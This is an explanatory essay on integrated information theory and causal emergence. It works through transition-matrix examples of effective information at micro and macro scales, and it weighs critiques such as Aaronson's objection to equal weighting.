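# Choosing the scale of causal analysis in integrated information theory and causal emergence

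## What does it mean to choose a scale for a causal analysis?

Integrated information theory (IIT) is a theory of consciousness that the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi introduced in 2004 and has since revised several times with colleagues. It holds that a physical system is conscious if its parts together have a kind of causal power over the system itself that they lack separately, and it provides a mathematical measure of that power. Causal emergence is a newer line of research, partly an offshoot of IIT, on how the strength of cause and effect in a system changes when one describes the system more coarsely. Both depend on the scale at which one describes the system, which most scientists choose for convenience.

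One investigator might treat a patch of cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, as several thousand neurons, each of which either fires or stays silent in a given millisecond. Another might treat it as a few dozen minicolumns (narrow vertical groups of about a hundred neurons) and record how many cells in each group fire over a tenth of a second. Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues (2026), in *Integrated information theory*, separate three choices in any such description: how to divide the matter into discrete units, how to define the states those units can take, and how much time passes between one state and the next. Together, these choices make up a grain.

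The neuroscientist Erik Hoel changes the units, their states and the time step all at once in a simulated network of nine neuron-like units, described in full in his dissertation, *Brain Organization and Information Integration* (Hoel, 2016). At the finer grain, each unit has two states, so the network has 512 possible states. At the coarser grain, the units form three groups of three, and each group is "inhibited" (all silent), "receptive" (some firing) or "bursting" (all firing), so the network has 27 possible states. The time step is twice as long at the coarser grain, but the wiring is the same. An engineer can likewise describe a logic circuit as transistors with varying voltages, as gates that output 0 or 1, or as registers that hold a number from one clock tick to the next. Most of the possible descriptions are worthless, and *Quantifying emergent complexity* gives the example of grouping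 a computer's logic gates at random.

The choice of scale affects what investigators measure. According to *Consciousness and complexity*, a review of attempts to measure the complexity of brain activity, treating whole cortical areas over seconds leaves so few possible states that the brain looks less varied than it is. Recording single neurons over a few milliseconds makes causal interactions look weaker than they are, because synapses often fail to transmit and signals between distant areas can take hundreds of milliseconds to arrive.

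For most purposes one can accept this and pick the scale that suits the job, but consciousness is a harder case. On a widely held view, a system is conscious because of its organization, meaning the pattern of causes and effects among its parts or the functions they perform, regardless of its material. Anyone who holds this view has to say at which scale the organization counts. A computer simulation of a patch of cortex might reproduce the pattern of influence among the neurons step for step, while the transistors running it influence one another in a pattern quite unlike that of the molecules inside a neuron. The two systems would then match at the scale of neurons but differ at the scale of their smallest parts, so whether the computer is judged conscious may depend on which scale counts.

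### A system of two units

*Intrinsic units* (Marshall, Findlay and colleagues, 2026) uses a system of two units, A and B, each on (1) or off (0). The system's state is written as A's value followed by B's: 00, 01, 10 or 11. The probability that a unit is on at the next step depends only on the present state, so the system is Markovian. If both units are on, each stays on with probability 0.95. If both are off, each turns on with probability 0.05. If only one is on, it stays on with probability 0.05 and the other turns on with probability 0.06.

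Within a step the two units draw their lots separately, so one can multiply. From 11, the chance that both stay on is 0.95 × 0.95, or 0.9025. Doing this for every pair of present and next states gives the transition probability matrix (TPM):

| Present state | Next: 00 | Next: 01 | Next: 10 | Next: 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0.9025 | 0.0475 | 0.0475 | 0.0025 |
| 01 | 0.8930 | 0.0470 | 0.0570 | 0.0030 |
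| 10 | 0.8930 | 0.0570 | 0.0470 | 0.0030 |
| 11 | 0.0025 | 0.0475 | 0.0475 | 0.9025 |

A and B are the micro units here, the finest units in the causal model. Marshall and colleagues take the unusual view that a physical system at its finest level is this table, its TPM, with no mass or charge underlying the probabilities.

Each row records what happens after an intervention that puts the system into a particular state, such as 01, regardless of its previous state. This intervention is written do(01), a notation that comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Emergence and Causality in Complex Systems*, explain his distinction between association, which can be found by observation alone, and intervention, which requires changing the system. Suppose that a third unit, missing from the model, turns A on at one step and B on at the next. An observer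 would find that A predicts B, even though switching A on would have no effect on B. Marshall and colleagues assume that the model leaves nothing out, in which case the observed and interventional probabilities agree.

Watching a system and intervening on it still differ in how often each state occurs. The table implies that the two-unit system, left to run, spends about 88 percent of its time in 00 and about 2.5 percent in 11, so an average over its natural behaviour would contain very little about what 11 leads to. Researchers in both IIT and causal emergence instead weight every state equally, as if an experimenter had put the system into each of the four equally often. *Flickering Emergences*, a paper on information-theoretic treatments of emergence, describes equal weighting as a statistical approximation of an experiment, which removes the bias from uneven frequencies.

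The pair can also be treated as a single macro unit, α, which is on when A and B are both on and off otherwise. Setting α to "on" means putting the system into 11. Setting it to "off" is ambiguous, because three micro states fit. Hoel's rule is to put the system into each of the three equally often and average the results. The chances of reaching 11 from 00, 01 and 10 are 0.0025, 0.0030 and 0.0030, so α goes from off to on with probability 0.0028. Once on, it stays on with probability 0.9025. The macro TPM has two rows, and α nearly always keeps its current state.

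Weighting macro states equally is a different experiment from weighting micro states equally. If α is on half the time, then 11 gets half the weight and the other three micro states get a sixth each, whereas equal weighting at the micro level gives each state a quarter. Hoel gives this shift as part of the reason a macro description can score higher than the micro description beneath it.

α's table follows by arithmetic from the micro TPM, the grouping and the averaging rule. This is an example of what philosophers call supervenience, in which the micro facts fix the macro facts. Different micro facts can still give the same macro facts. In a second system, each unit comes on with probability 0.95 if A and B are both on and 0.0532 otherwise. Every entry in the first three rows of the micro table changes, but α's table stays the same to four decimal places, so an investigator who looks only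 at α cannot tell the two systems apart. Philosophers call this multiple realizability, and it is the two-unit version of the cortex and its simulation.

The grouping that produced α is an example of coarse-graining, in which the macro state depends on how many micro units are on. Another method, black-boxing, uses selected parts to represent the whole. For example, the macro unit's state could be defined as A's state, ignoring B. The units and the time step are the same as before, but "on" now covers 10 and 11. A is next on with probability 0.05 from 10 and 0.95 from 11, which averages to 0.5. Changing only the definition of its states has turned a unit that reliably kept its state into one whose "on" state is equally likely to be followed by on or off.

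The four states of a system with two units, A and B, can be sorted into "on" and "off" in 14 ways that use both labels. A macro unit may also have an update grain of two, which means that its state depends on two successive updates of A and B. For example, it might count as on only if both units were on both times. Two updates give 16 possible sequences, which can be sorted in 65,534 ways, again using both labels.

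### Integrated information theory and causal emergence

IIT starts from experience and infers what its physical substrate must be like. In *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0*, Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues (2022) take it as certain that experience exists and list five further properties, the axioms, that they think hold of every conceivable experience. It exists for the one who has it (intrinsicality), it is specific (information), it is a single whole (integration), it has definite content, no more and no less (exclusion), and it has structure (composition). Each axiom has a corresponding postulate about the physical substrate. Together, the postulates require that the units have causes and effects within the system itself, and that this cause-effect power be specific, unitary, definite and structured. System integrated information, written φ_s, measures how much more a system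 in its current state constrains its own past and future as a whole than its parts do when the system is divided at its weakest point. A set of units with more φ_s than any overlapping set is a complex, which is a substrate of consciousness according to the theory.

The formula for φ_s is still changing. *Intrinsic cause-effect power* (2025) revises it to make explicit that a system must supply itself with a range of alternative states. The exclusion postulate requires a system to have a definite grain as well as definite borders. The published version of *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* describes candidate grains for the brain ranging from regions through groups of neurons, single neurons and molecules to quarks, with update intervals from minutes to microseconds.

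Causal emergence is the claim that a macro description can carry more causal information than the micro description that determines it. Hoel and his co-authors measure this with effective information, which is roughly how much knowing a system's current state reduces uncertainty about its next state when an experimenter sets all states equally often. They find that the macro description can score higher when the micro units are noisy or redundant. They dispute the argument that macro causes add nothing because the micro description already contains every detail. Effective information involves no assumption about consciousness, and one can accept the measure while rejecting IIT. Yuan and colleagues also describe a rival approach, due to Fernando Rosas and co-authors, whose definition does not require grouping micro states in advance.

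The two programmes have a common origin. According to Quanta Magazine's *A Theory of Reality as More Than the Sum of Its Parts* (2017), Hoel came to Madison for graduate school in 2010, and Tononi asked him to work out how information relates to scale. They hoped to learn which size of neuronal group has the most integrated information. Until then, Hoel writes, researchers had characterized integrated information only at a single micro grain, although Tononi had already suggested that it might peak at a coarser one. Hoel, Larissa Albantakis and Tononi started with a simpler measure, effective information, and published their result in 2013. *An Exact Theory of Causal Emergence for Linear Stochastic Iteration Systems*, a later paper from outside the group, credits Hoel with the initial quantitative theory of causal emergence. The group returned to the original problem in *Can the macro beat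 the micro?* (2016), which extends the comparison of scales to integrated information.

### What an objective answer would require

A neuroscientist who wants to predict future recordings may use whatever scale predicts them best, and a colleague with other interests may use another. Hoel says explicitly that finding a best causal scale does not stop anyone from studying the brain at other scales. But whether a patient under anaesthesia feels anything should not depend on which instrument is used to measure the brain. Albantakis and colleagues make this a general requirement of IIT, writing that what exists from the intrinsic perspective "must be observer-independent and cannot be arbitrary".

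An objective answer is one that every competent investigator would reach from facts about the system alone. The strategy in both programmes is to compute a measure at every grain and choose the grain where it is highest. Hoel compares this to channel capacity in information theory, the largest amount of information that a channel can carry. Engineers find the capacity by searching over all the ways of feeding signals into the channel, and the result is a property of the channel regardless of who does the search.

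Maximizing removes the choice among grains, but several other choices must be removed too. The search has to start from a finest level. Marshall and colleagues define micro units as the finest that one can observe and manipulate, which leaves open whether "can" refers to physics or to the available equipment. The search also requires a list of admissible groupings, and the two programmes already differ on what to include. In his 2013 work, Hoel bars any grouping that requires telling 01 from 10, which excludes the black box that reads off A alone, while Marshall and colleagues count it among their 14. Two careful people with the same TPM could therefore search different lists. Finally, the search requires a measure, a reason to prefer that measure and its equal weights to the alternatives, and either a unique maximum or a principled way to break ties.

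Investigators working with real tissue still make most of these choices by hand. *Integrated information structure collapses with anesthetic loss of conscious arousal in Drosophila* analyzes recordings from fruit flies awake and under anaesthesia. The researchers had to convert continuous voltages into on and off states, and they split the voltages at the median so that every channel would have equal entropy (the same spread between on and off). This is a sensible convention, but they note that in principle the threshold, the time delay and the choice between single neurons and populations should all come from whichever description maximizes integrated information for the whole system.

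## How can a coarser description carry more causal information than a finer one?

In *Quantifying causal emergence shows that macro can beat micro*, Hoel, Albantakis and Tononi (2013) argue that grouping states together can make the steps from one state to the next more reliable and more distinct. Grouping also discards detail, which reduces the information a description carries about causes and effects, but they argue that in some systems the gain is larger than this loss.

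Hoel and colleagues use a measure called effective information (EI). An experimenter sets each micro state equally often, and EI is the mutual information between these states and the states that follow, which is the number of bits by which knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. The experimenter then groups the micro states into macro states and repeats the procedure, setting each macro state equally often and averaging over its micro states. After doing this for every permitted grouping, the experimenter keeps the one with the highest EI. If its EI is higher than that of the micro description, the difference in bits is the amount of causal emergence. If no grouping has a higher EI, Hoel and colleagues call this causal reduction, and the micro description remains the best causal model.

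The search grows quickly with the size of the system. It takes 5 computations of EI for two binary units, 27 for three and 180 for four, according to Hoel's dissertation, which reprints the 2013 paper with its supplement.

Anyone who already has the TPM can skip the experiment, because EI depends on nothing else. Yuan and colleagues write it as a function of the table alone, which amounts to:

EI = (1/n) Σᵢ Σⱼ p(j|i) log₂ [ p(j|i) / q(j) ]

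Here p(j|i) is the probability of moving from state i to state j, and q(j) is the average of column j, which is the probability of reaching j when all present states are equally likely. If all the rows are the same, the present state makes no difference to what follows and EI is 0. If every state leads with certainty to one successor and no two states share a successor, EI reaches its maximum, log₂ n.

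The formula is easier to work with in terms of entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. Entropy is 0 when the outcome is certain and log₂ k when k outcomes are equally likely. EI is the entropy of the average row minus the average entropy of the rows. This is how much knowing the present state reduces uncertainty about the next state, on average.

### Four states merged into two

Hoel (2016), in *When the map is better than the territory*, analyzes a system with four states. If the system is in state 1, 2 or 3, it moves to any of those three states with equal probability. If it is in state 4, it always stays there.

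| Present state | Next: 1 | Next: 2 | Next: 3 | Next: 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| 2 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| 3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Each column adds up to 1, so if the experimenter sets the four states equally often, each is also the next state a quarter of the time. The entropy of the next state is therefore log₂ 4, or 2 bits. Each of the first three rows has an entropy of log₂ 3, or 1.585 bits, and the last row has an entropy of 0, so the average is 1.19 bits. EI is 2 − 1.19, or 0.81 bits. Dividing by the maximum of 2 bits gives a normalized EI of 0.41, which Hoel and his co-authors call effectiveness.

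Merging states 1, 2 and 3 gives one macro state, M. Setting the system to M means putting it into 1, 2 or 3 with equal probability. Each of these leads only to 1, 2 or 3, so the system is certain to stay in M. State 4 still leads only to itself, so each of the macro TPM's two rows has a single certain outcome. When the system is set to M or 4 with equal probability, the next state is also equally likely to be M or 4, which is 1 bit of entropy. Knowing the present state removes all of this uncertainty, so EI is 1 bit, 0.19 bits more than before the merger, and normalized EI is 1.

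In both descriptions, knowing the present state lets one predict only whether the next state will be state 4. When all four micro states are equally likely, the answer is "no" three times out of four, so it carries 0.81 bits. When M and 4 are equally likely, so are "yes" and "no", and the answer carries a full bit. The gain comes with the same shift in weights as in the two-unit system, here raising the weight on state 4 from a quarter to a half. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson objects in *Higher-level causation exists (but I wish it didn’t)* that the macro weights should follow from the micro weights, which would give M a weight of three quarters and eliminate the gain.

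The gain can be much larger. Suppose each of n − 1 states is equally likely to move to any of those n − 1 states, and the remaining state always stays put. The micro EI falls towards 0 as n grows, reaching about 0.01 bits with 1,024 states, while merging the n − 1 states into one always gives 1 bit. In another of Hoel's examples, EI rises to 1 bit even though several of the merged states have different transition probabilities.

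### Noise, shared effects and the number of states

Two things can keep EI below its maximum. A state may lead to several different next states, which is noise, or several states may lead to the same next state. Hoel and his co-authors measure these with determinism and degeneracy:

determinism = 1 − (average entropy of the rows) / log₂ n

degeneracy = 1 − (entropy of the average row) / log₂ n

Normalized EI is determinism minus degeneracy, and multiplying it by log₂ n gives EI. *Causal Emergence 2.0* (2025) relates the two terms to older ideas about causation. Determinism generalizes sufficiency, the condition that the cause guarantees the effect. Degeneracy reduces necessity, the condition that the effect would not have happened without the cause.

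In the four-state chain, all the loss comes from noise. A second chain has the same EI, but all its loss comes from degeneracy, meaning that several states lead to the same next state. States 1, 2 and 3 all move to state 1 with certainty, while state 4 stays put as before. Someone who finds the system in state 1 cannot tell which of the three states it came from. Merging 1, 2 and 3 gives the same macro TPM as in the noisy chain. Yuan and colleagues present a similar pair of systems, one noisy and one degenerate, with equal normalized EI and a shared macro description.

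| | Noisy chain | Degenerate chain | Either chain with 1, 2 and 3 merged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum EI, log₂ n (bits) | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Entropy of the average row (bits) | 2 | 0.81 | 1 |
| Average entropy of the rows (bits) | 1.19 | 0 | 0 |
| EI (bits) | 0.81 | 0.81 | 1 |
| Determinism | 0.41 | 1 | 1 |
| Degeneracy | 0 | 0.59 | 0 |
| Normalized EI | 0.41 | 0.41 | 1 |

The 2013 paper splits any change in EI into a part due to size and a part due to effectiveness. Merging states reduces log₂ n from 2 bits to 1, which would lower EI by 0.41 bits if effectiveness stayed at 0.41. But effectiveness rises to 1, which adds 0.59 bits, for a net gain of 0.19 bits. The size part is always negative for a macro description, so causal emergence requires that merging remove enough noise or shared effects to outweigh the loss from having fewer states.

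Size matters because a cause with more alternatives can make more of a difference. Hoel compares a switch that turns a bulb on or off with a dial that sets another bulb to any of 256 brightness levels. Both work perfectly, so both have an effectiveness of 1, but the switch has an EI of 1 bit and the dial has an EI of 8 bits.

Merging therefore lowers EI when there is no uncertainty to remove. Suppose a system cycles through four states in a fixed order, from 1 to 2 to 3 to 4 and back to 1. Its EI is 2 bits, the maximum for four states. Merging 1 with 3 and 2 with 4 leaves a system that alternates between "odd" and "even". This system is just as reliable, but its EI is only 1 bit. The supplement to the 2013 paper gives a larger example, a circuit of nine noiseless logic gates that computes exclusive-or (its output is on if exactly one of its two inputs is on). The circuit has an EI of 7.43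 bits at the level of the gates and 2 bits as a single macro mechanism.

Grouping states poorly can also lower EI, even in a system where a better grouping would raise it. In the noisy chain, merging state 1 with 2 and state 3 with 4 lowers EI from 0.81 to 0.08 bits because it combines the one predictable state with a random one.

Hoel and colleagues also find gains in small networks of units. In one, units A and B are the inputs to C and D, which are in turn the inputs to A and B. The published values fit units that come on for certain if both their inputs are on and with probability 0.3 otherwise. The micro EI is 1.15 bits out of a possible 4. The best grouping turns each pair into a macro unit that is on only when both members are on. Noise turns on a single unit with probability 0.3 but both members of a pair with probability 0.3 × 0.3, or 0.09, so it is much less likely to turn on a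 macro unit. The EI of the grouped network is 1.55 bits out of a possible 2, and they attribute 91 percent of the improvement in effectiveness to reduced noise. Yuan and colleagues also evaluate a bad grouping of the same network, with an EI of only 0.18 bits. This value results if each macro unit copies one member of its pair and ignores the other.

Another network has no noise. Its six AND gates form three pairs, and both gates in a pair take their inputs from the pair before, so they turn on or off together. The states 00, 01 and 10 in one pair all have the same effect on the next pair. Treating each pair as one unit that copies the unit before it raises EI from 2.43 to 3 bits.

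Grouping over time can help in the same way. In the nine-unit network of neuron-like cells described earlier, each unit responds to its inputs over two updates and produces its output over the next two. Over a pair of updates, the micro description has an EI of 0.59 bits and an effectiveness of 0.033, while the coarser description has an EI of 3.51 bits and an effectiveness of 0.74. The micro description has 2¹⁸ states over two updates, too many for an exhaustive search, so the claim that this grouping is the best is an assumption based on smaller examples.

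### A causal model as a code

Hoel's 2016 paper explains these gains with Claude Shannon's theory of communication, in which a channel is a table giving the probability that each input symbol will come out as each output symbol. A TPM is the same kind of table, with interventions as inputs and next states as outputs. How much information passes through a channel depends on how often the sender uses each symbol, and the channel's capacity is the most it can carry under any pattern of use.

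A sender who treats the four states of the noisy chain as four symbols tries to send 2 bits per step. The receiver cannot tell which of states 1, 2 and 3 the sender chose, so noise destroys 1.19 bits on average. A sender who instead uses "any of 1, 2 and 3" for 0 and state 4 for 1 sends only 1 bit per step, but without error. No code can do better, because the capacity of this channel is 1 bit per step. In Hoel's example, a 12-bit message takes 6 steps in the micro code but is almost certain to contain errors, while the macro code takes 12 steps and makes none. On his account, a macro description of a system is an error-correcting code for its causal structure.

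This removes much of the paradox, because the macro description adds nothing to what the system can transmit. The micro EI is lower because weighting the four states equally is a poor way to use this channel, and merging states replaces that weighting with a better one. Varley and Hoel (2022), in *Emergence as the conversion of information*, make a related point about a system left to its natural behaviour. Coarse-graining can preserve or reduce the total mutual information between the system's past and its future, but cannot increase it. They interpret a rise in EI as the conversion of causally irrelevant information, such as uncertainty about transitions, into causally relevant information.

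Hoel calls the highest EI that any allowed model of a system reaches its causal capacity. It cannot exceed the channel capacity and may fall short of it, because grouping states produces only some of the possible weightings. To test how close it can get, he simulated a system of eight units and estimated its channel capacity by searching millions of random weightings. He then allowed progressively more operations in building the macro model: grouping some units, black-boxing another, and fixing another in a chosen starting state. The best EI came closer to the channel capacity with each operation he added. This supports the analogy, but it also means that a system's causal capacity depends on which modelling choices one permits.

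The analogy also identifies systems in which coarse-graining cannot help. If every row of a TPM contains the same probabilities in a different order, and all the columns have the same sum, equal weighting already achieves the channel capacity. The four-state cycle is an example. EI cannot rise in any system that is fully deterministic and has no degeneracy. If physics is like that at its finest level, no coarser description can have higher EI. Hoel regards whether physics is like that as an open question, and adds that the theory would still be useful where the finest level is unknown, hard to model or subject to noise at the limits of measurement. *Consilience in Causation* accordingly treats causal emergence as relative to a chosen starting point, which in neuroscience might be individual synapses. A gain over that starting point does not show that the macro description would also have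 higher EI than a description at the finest physical level.

### Do macro causes have any work to do?

Hoel draws a philosophical conclusion from the mathematics. He told Quanta Magazine that causal emergence is a way of claiming that "your agent description is really real", meaning that a person's intentions can be causes rather than just summaries of what the atoms are doing.

The best-known argument to the contrary comes from the philosopher Jaegwon Kim. Suppose that a pain supervenes on a pattern of firing neurons. If the firing is enough to make the hand draw back, the pain has nothing left to contribute. Counting the pain as a cause too would give the movement two complete causes, like a death caused by two simultaneous shots that were each fatal. Kim concludes that the lower-level cause excludes the higher-level one. He was concerned with the mind, but his reasoning doesn't depend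 on anything specific to pain, and others have extended it to chemistry, biology and every other science above physics.

Hoel and colleagues accept that the micro facts fix the macro facts and that, in a given system at a given time, causation occurs at only one level. They deny that this must be the micro level just because it contains every detail. In their view, causation occurs at the level with the highest effective information, and if that is a macro level, the micro causes must be dropped to avoid double counting.

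A defender of Kim can accept every EI value and still resist the 2013 argument. In the noisy chain, a system in state 1 is certain to be in M at the next step, so state 1 is sufficient for that effect on its own, whatever the average strength of the chain's causal relations. The argument therefore needs a further premise, that effects are caused at the level with the strongest causal relations overall. The calculation cannot establish this. *Quantifying emergent complexity*, Hoel's recent revision of the theory, defends something like this premise by separating prediction from causation. Knowing every particle in a room would in theory let one predict a thermostat's reading, but a list of particles would be a poor account of what causes the reading.

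In 1992, the philosopher Stephen Yablo proposed another way to defend macro causes. He holds that a cause should be proportional to its effect, with enough detail to bring the effect about and no more. In his example, a pigeon that has learned to peck at red things pecks at a scarlet one. The scarlet was sufficient, but the red is the better candidate for the cause, because any other shade of red would have had the same result. Similarly, M is proportional to the effect of being in M at the next step, while state 1 is too specific, because state 2 or 3 would have had the same effect.

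The supplement to the 2013 paper connects proportionality with degeneracy. When two micro causes converge on one effect, Yablo and, later, Christian List and Peter Menzies see a possible reason not to count the micro level as the cause. Larry Shapiro and Elliott Sober have argued that causes need not be proportional to their effects.

Proportionality and EI do not always favour the same level. Suppose the four-state cycle has just moved to an even state. The proportional cause is that it was in an odd state, and "state 1" is again too specific. Yet EI is 2 bits for the four states and 1 bit for odd and even, so the 2013 theory treats only the four states as causal. Yablo's test applies to one effect at a time, so different effects of the same system can have causes at different levels. The test supports the claim that macro states can be causes, but not the stronger claim that causes exist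 at only one level.

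## Is the gain at the coarser scale a fact about the system or about the measure?

The micro and macro values of EI come from different experiments, because setting macro states equally often does not set micro states equally often. In the noisy four-state chain, merging states 1, 2 and 3 into M raises the weight on state 4 from 1/4 to 1/2. EI might therefore be higher for the macro description because that description is better, or only because it was measured with a better experiment.

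To tell these apart, one can run the macro experiment and record the micro states. Setting the system to M half the time puts it in states 1, 2 and 3 a sixth of the time each, and in state 4 the other half. The next states then have the same four probabilities, 1/6, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/2, and an entropy of 1.79 bits. States 1, 2 and 3 each leave 1.585 bits of uncertainty about the next state and together come up half the time, so the average uncertainty is 0.79 bits. Subtracting this from 1.79 gives 1 bit for the micro description, the same as for the macro description, so the gain of 0.19 bits disappears.

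Merging states 1, 2 and 3 loses no information in this chain, because they behave identically. The same is not quite true of the two-unit system, whose macro unit α is on only when A and B are both on. The table gives the mutual information between present and next states, in bits, for both systems under both experiments.

| Experiment | Chain, four states | Chain, merged | A and B, four states | A and B, as α |
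|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every micro state equally often | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.64 |
| Every macro state equally often | 1 | 1 | 0.88 | 0.75 |

Under either experiment, the micro description carries at least as much information as the macro description. Causal emergence appears only when the micro value comes from the upper row and the macro value from the lower row. For A and B, this gives a gain of 0.04 bits, from 0.71 to 0.75. Changing the experiment adds 0.17 bits, and grouping the states then removes 0.13.

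### Why grouping cannot add information

The pattern in the table holds for every system and every grouping. Let X be the present micro state and Y the next one, and let U and V be the groups they fall into. Then

I(X;Y) = I(U;V) + I(X;Y|U) + I(U;Y|V)

where I(X;Y) is mutual information and a vertical bar means "given". The second term on the right is what the exact present state adds about the next state once one knows its group. The third is what the present group tells one about which member of the next group will occur. Neither can be negative, so the macro description can at best equal the micro description. This is a case of the data processing inequality, a theorem in information theory on which no processing of a signal can add information about its source. In the four-state cycle, the odd-even grouping keeps 1 bit, and the second term accounts for the other.

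If the experimenter chooses the best weights separately for each level, the gain disappears, because any weighting of macro states corresponds to some weighting of micro states that carries at least as much information. A macro description can have higher EI only because the theory prescribes equal weights at each level.

### What the critics object to

Aaronson made this objection in 2017 with a system of eight states. States 1 to 7 all lead to state 1, and state 8 leads to itself. The micro EI is about 0.54 bits, and merging the first seven states raises it to 1 bit. He calls the result a "normalization trick". He points out that anyone who knows the exact micro state can work out the macro state, and so can predict at least as well as someone who knows only the macro state. He had noticed the same assumption of equal weights in IIT but had not pressed the point, because his main objection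 to IIT did not depend on it. He thinks the whole case for causal emergence does.

Aaronson accepts that macro causes exist. He told Quanta Magazine that he could find little in Hoel's work that "the world's most orthodox reductionist would disagree with". Hoel asked why reductionists were then disagreeing. Aaronson replied that he scratched his nose because it itched, and that his nose also consists of particles whose quantum state and laws determine its behaviour, at least in probability. He sees no conflict between the two statements, but he rejects the further claim that causes like itches pose a special difficulty for reductionism. Hoel sent him a five-page response, which Aaronson posted while standing by his objection.

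Eberhardt and Lee (2022), in *Causal Emergence: When Distortions in a Map Obscure the Territory*, likewise object that the equal weights come from outside the system. They also criticize the averaging, because setting a macro state is ambiguous when its micro states have different effects, and because grouping the states and then leaving out a variable can give a different answer from leaving out the variable first.

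The noisy chain can illustrate both problems. Suppose we merge state 1 with 2 and state 3 with 4. From state 3, the system has a one-in-three chance of landing in the second pair, and from state 4 it is certain to. The macro TPM gives the average, two in three, which is wrong for both states. It also gives a system in the first pair a 5/9 chance of being there two steps later, whereas the micro TPM gives 2/3. The search would reject this grouping for its low EI, but EI does not test for such mismatches. In *Quantifying emergent complexity*, Hoel checks each grouping for consistency with the micro dynamics and discards those that fail.

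The philosopher Joe Dewhurst asks in the title of a 2021 paper whether causal emergence from effective information (EI) is "neither causal nor emergent". Comolatti and Hoel summarize his objection as the worry that EI captures causal explanation rather than causation itself. The objection would remain even if everyone agreed on the weights, since a higher EI might only indicate the more useful explanation.

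### Must both levels undergo the same interventions?

Hoel anticipated part of this in 2016. He grants that the experimenter supplies the weights but argues that they reveal an existing causal structure, and that a system's natural inputs might also match some macro description. Aaronson replies that natural inputs could equally follow many other distributions.

Hoel's better argument, in *Quantifying emergent complexity*, is that tying the macro weights to the micro weights gives absurd results in ordinary science. To measure how strongly a switch controls a bulb, one would have to weight each switch position by the number of atomic arrangements that could realize it. An electrician tries the switch up and down and ignores those numbers. This seems right as a defence of the macro experiment, but it does not justify subtracting a micro value that comes from a different experiment. When the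 electrician flips the switch, a full micro description would reveal at least as much about the bulb as the macro description does.

The Intrinsic Perspective's *a primer on causal emergence*, a post in Hoel's newsletter, offers another defence of equal weights. It compares them to an A/B test, in which the experimenter assigns each of two conditions half the time so that only the conditional probabilities matter. But the conditional probabilities would be the same if the experimenter assigned one condition three quarters of the time. Randomizing removes hidden common causes, and an even split is merely convenient. EI does depend on the split, so the analogy supports intervening on a system but not the choice of equal weights.

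Another of Hoel's 2016 examples shows that changing the weights can raise EI without any grouping. In a system of eight states, six lead to any of the eight with equal probability, and the other two each lead to themselves. EI is 0.63 bits. Leaving the six random states out of the model, which amounts to giving them no weight, raises EI to 1 bit. Hoel treats the smaller model as another kind of macro description. One could equally say that the experimenter has stopped testing the states that behave unpredictably.

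### A dozen measures of causation

If the gain came entirely from one measure and its equal weights, other measures should not reproduce it. Comolatti and Hoel (2022), in *Causal Emergence Is Widespread Across Measures of Causation* (revised in 2025 as *Consilience in Causation*), collected twelve measures of causal strength from philosophy, psychology, statistics and other fields. They argue that nearly all of the measures combine sufficiency and necessity. Sufficiency is the probability of the effect given the cause, and necessity is 1 minus the probability of the effect when something other than the cause occurs.

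The philosopher Ellery Eells, for example, measured causal strength as the probability of the effect with the cause minus its probability without it, which equals sufficiency plus necessity minus 1. Dividing this difference by the sufficiency gives a measure based on David Lewis's theory of causation, and dividing it by the necessity gives the psychologist Patricia Cheng's. Comolatti and Hoel also include EI and its single-transition version, effect information, which is the logarithm of the factor by which the cause raises the probability of the effect.

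They tested the measures on a simulated system of 16 states in two groups of eight, ON and OFF. From any state, the system jumps to the other group, where it reaches one main target with a set probability and each of the other states with an equal share of the remaining probability. They added noise by lowering the probability of the main target, and degeneracy by making more states share the same main target. The macro description is the same at every setting, with ON always leading to OFF and OFF to ON. For each measure, they subtracted the micro value from the macro value for a main transition, an unlikely transition, and the average over all transitions.

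Any measure that asks what would have happened without the cause needs weights for the alternatives. Comolatti and Hoel tried three sets of weights and describe a weakness in each:

- **Equal weights on all states.** These can count far-fetched alternatives. If a friend fails to water your plant and it dies, the Queen of England's failure to water it counts as a cause too.
- **Observed weights, the long-run frequency of each state.** A system that has settled into one state never shows an alternative, so it would have no causation. A light switch's power over the bulb would depend on the habits of the household.
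- **Local weights, shared equally among the present state and those that differ from it in one binary digit.** These avoid both problems, but they depend on how one labels the states, and someone must decide how local is local enough.

Every measure gave a higher value for the macro description in at least some cases, mostly where the micro description had a lot of noise or degeneracy. The gains were largest for unlikely transitions. Some of these had positive values at the macro level but negative values at the micro level, because the cause made the effect less likely. A lopsided version of the system, with 13 states in one group and 3 in the other, gave similar results. A small network of noisy logic gates, whose macro TPM was not fixed in advance, also gave similar results for most measures.

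The exception was EI when averaged over all transitions under the observed weights, which makes it equal to ordinary mutual information. Comolatti and Hoel acknowledge that Aaronson had raised this point, but reply that mutual information is not traditionally a causal measure, that single transitions still show gains, and that EI is merely the most conservative of the measures.

This does not quite answer Aaronson's objection. He asks that the two levels have compatible weights, and such weights need not come from passive observation. An experimenter can impose the weights 1/6, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/2 on the noisy chain by intervention. This severs common causes just as imposing equal weights does, and the gain in EI still disappears. The observed weights matter here because each macro frequency is the sum of the corresponding micro frequencies, so the weights at the two levels are always compatible.

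By the same reasoning, the exception is wider than Comolatti and Hoel report. In the system with two groups of eight, equal weights on the 16 states give each group a weight of one half. Equal weights on the two groups do the same, so average EI cannot rise at the macro scale. In the lopsided system, equal weights on the micro states give the larger group a weight of 13/16. If every jump is completely random within its group, EI rises from 0.70 bits at the micro scale to 1 bit at the macro scale.

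The local weights that Comolatti and Hoel use for their main results have the same problem. Around 0000, they cover four states in ON and one in OFF, whereas the macro description weights ON and OFF equally. With completely random jumps, the effect information is 0.32 bits for the step from 0000 to 1111, compared with 1 bit for the step from ON to OFF. With equal weights on all 16 states, both are 1 bit.

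### The gains that do not depend on the weights

Eells's measure behaves differently. In the noisy chain, state 1 leads to state 2 with probability 1/3. If the system is instead in one of the other three states, with equal weights, it reaches state 2 with probability 2/9. The strength of state 1 as a cause of state 2 is the difference, 0.11. Using the weights from the macro experiment raises this to 0.20. M always leads to M and state 4 never leads to M, so the macro value is 1, which is higher than the micro value under either set of weights.

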